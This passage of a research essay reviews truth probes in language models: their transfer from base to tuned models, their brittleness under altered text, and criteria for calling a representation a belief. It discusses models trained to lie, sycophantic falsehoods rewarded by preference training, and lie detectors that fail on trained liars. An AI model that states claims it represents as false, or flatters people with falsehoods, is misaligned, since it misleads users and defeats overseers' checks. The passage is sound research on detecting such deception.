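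Instructions in the prompt can also affect how well a probe transfers. At some layers, placing "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city sharply reduced the accuracy of probes trained on bare statements. But instructions also made some probes more general. At layer 25, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple facts without an instruction and 1.0 with one. A probe that fails when the tuned model receives a chat template may therefore be failing because of the prompt, and success on bare statements may not carry over to a conversation. The study used only Instruct models, so it can't show whether tuning made the directions more sensitive to instructions.

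A probe could also fail because researchers chose the wrong direction, even though the information is still there. To avoid this problem, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, fitted a new probe each time they altered the text. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order, negated statements and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the altered text was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Their ten models included the base and Instruct versions of OLMo 7B.

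Every method started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As perplexity rose, even the refitted probes separated true from false statements less well. This decline appeared across datasets and models, although it was small in Gemma-3 4B. On MMLU, it was about as steep for questions the model normally answered correctly.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle, but their results also allow a narrower reading. A typo can make a name hard to recognise, so the model may still know the fact but fail to identify the subject. Machine translation can also change the meaning of a statement. It lowered the AUC without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation. Still, a probe's transfer on short, clean sentences is little evidence that it will work on other kinds of text. Testing the base and tuned versions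 of a model on the same altered statements would show whether tuning makes its truth signal more or less robust.

### From a truth signal to a belief

Philosophers have questioned whether such signals count as beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two earlier methods for measuring belief: a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained on labelled statements, and an unsupervised method from Burns and colleagues. Both failed to generalise "in very basic ways", and Levinstein and Herrmann argue that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

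Haller and colleagues answered part of the empirical objection. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had failed on negated statements, but when Haller and colleagues retrained the same kind of probe on negated text, it worked about as well as on the originals. The problem was in the trained probe, not the model's activations. The conceptual problem is harder to fix because, as Marks and Tegmark conceded, researchers cannot use uncontroversial statements to separate truth from common belief.

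There is still reason to look for beliefs in language models. In *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, a summary of their paper, Levinstein and Herrmann point out that tracking the truth often helps a system accomplish other goals. They regard whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) then sets out four criteria for calling a representation belief-like. The table applies them to a truth probe carried from a base model to its tuned version.

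| Criterion | What it requires | Relevant test on the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about facts the model should know | Score of the base probe on true and false statements |
| Coherence | Its verdicts on related statements fit together | Scores for a statement and its negation |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across topics | Transfer to topics and kinds of truth outside the training data |
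| Use | The model relies on it in producing its output | Steering along the base direction |

A high transfer score is mainly evidence that a probe is accurate. A probe that gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" a probability of 0.8 is accurate about the first statement, but it is incoherent because the two probabilities should sum to 1. Du and colleagues' steering results are evidence that the model uses the probed representation for plain facts, while Ying and colleagues' results on sycophantic lies are evidence against uniformity across domains. Herrmann and Levinstein draw on experiments that show the limits of relying on any one criterion.

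### When the probe and the answer disagree

If a tuned model asserts a claim that a transferred probe classifies as false, this does not by itself show that tuning taught the model to hide what it knows. Base models also disagree with their probes, as Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both base models, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). The table gives the accuracy of GPT-J's own answers, of a linear probe on its last layer, and of a weighted average of the model's and probe's probabilities.

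| Test | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by confidence, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds. A case resembles deception only if the probe is confidently right while the model is confidently wrong, and even then they do not claim that the model intends to deceive. Such cases were rare except on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. More often, the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was unsure, or each did better on a different set of questions. These differing strengths explain why averaging their probabilities helped on SciQ. For example, if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the probe gives it 0.4, the average is 0.65, which still favors the right answer.

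The probes had an advantage, since they learned from labelled examples while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. GPT-J's 50.4% on CREAK is no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues expect that a better prompt would change the pattern of disagreement. Both models are small by current standards, so the proportions may differ in newer ones. Even so, a gap between probe and answer counts as an effect of tuning only if it is larger than the base model's gap.

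A probe may also classify a false claim as true when the model has not adopted it. *Did You Lie?* compares lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 reasoning models trained to lie, whose written reasoning gave evidence that their beliefs differed from what they stated. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. Preference training that rewards a falsehood is more like training a model to lie than prompting it to, so a truth probe validated on prompted lies could miss a belief that survived the training.

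### Designing a more convincing comparison

A better experiment would compare the SFT checkpoint with both the base model and the preference-trained checkpoint. Every checkpoint should process the same statements and replies, including false replies written in advance, with and without the chat template.

At each stage, researchers could compare the unchanged base probe with a newly fitted probe and a classifier that sees only the text. All three need the same split between training and test topics, and the test set needs to include negated statements. If the unchanged probe fails, researchers could try it again with a fitted map. If it then succeeds, tuning has probably changed how the information is encoded without removing it.

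The most important addition would be statements on which truth and human approval conflict. In the toy example below, one probe detects truth and the other detects approval.

| Reply | True | Raters approve | Truth probe | Approval probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome fact | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Unwelcome correction | Yes | No | 1 | −1 |
| Flattering falsehood | No | Yes | −1 | 1 |
| Unwelcome falsehood | No | No | −1 | −1 |

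On welcome facts and unwelcome falsehoods, both probes have an AUC of 1, so an experiment limited to these cases couldn't distinguish them. On unwelcome corrections and flattering falsehoods, the truth probe still has an AUC of 1, but the approval probe has an AUC of 0. A reward model can help find cases of the second kind, because it sometimes scores a false reply above a true one.

The sample also has to be large enough to detect a modest change. At an AUC of 0.90, the usual 95% interval is about ±0.06 with 50 statements in each class and about ±0.03 with 200. Comparing two checkpoints on the same statements should give a more precise estimate of the difference, since a statement that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

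To isolate the effect of approval, researchers could start several preference-training runs from one SFT checkpoint. Some runs would reward flattering falsehoods, others would reward corrections, and the rest would use neutral pairs. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the representations drift by chance. The test should include claims that never appeared in training, so that a change in one memorised answer isn't mistaken for a change in how the model represents truth.

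The same experiment should include steering on the conflict cases, with random directions of equal size as a control. Researchers could then test whether pushing activations along the base model's truth direction makes the trained model withdraw a flattering falsehood as readily as the base model does.
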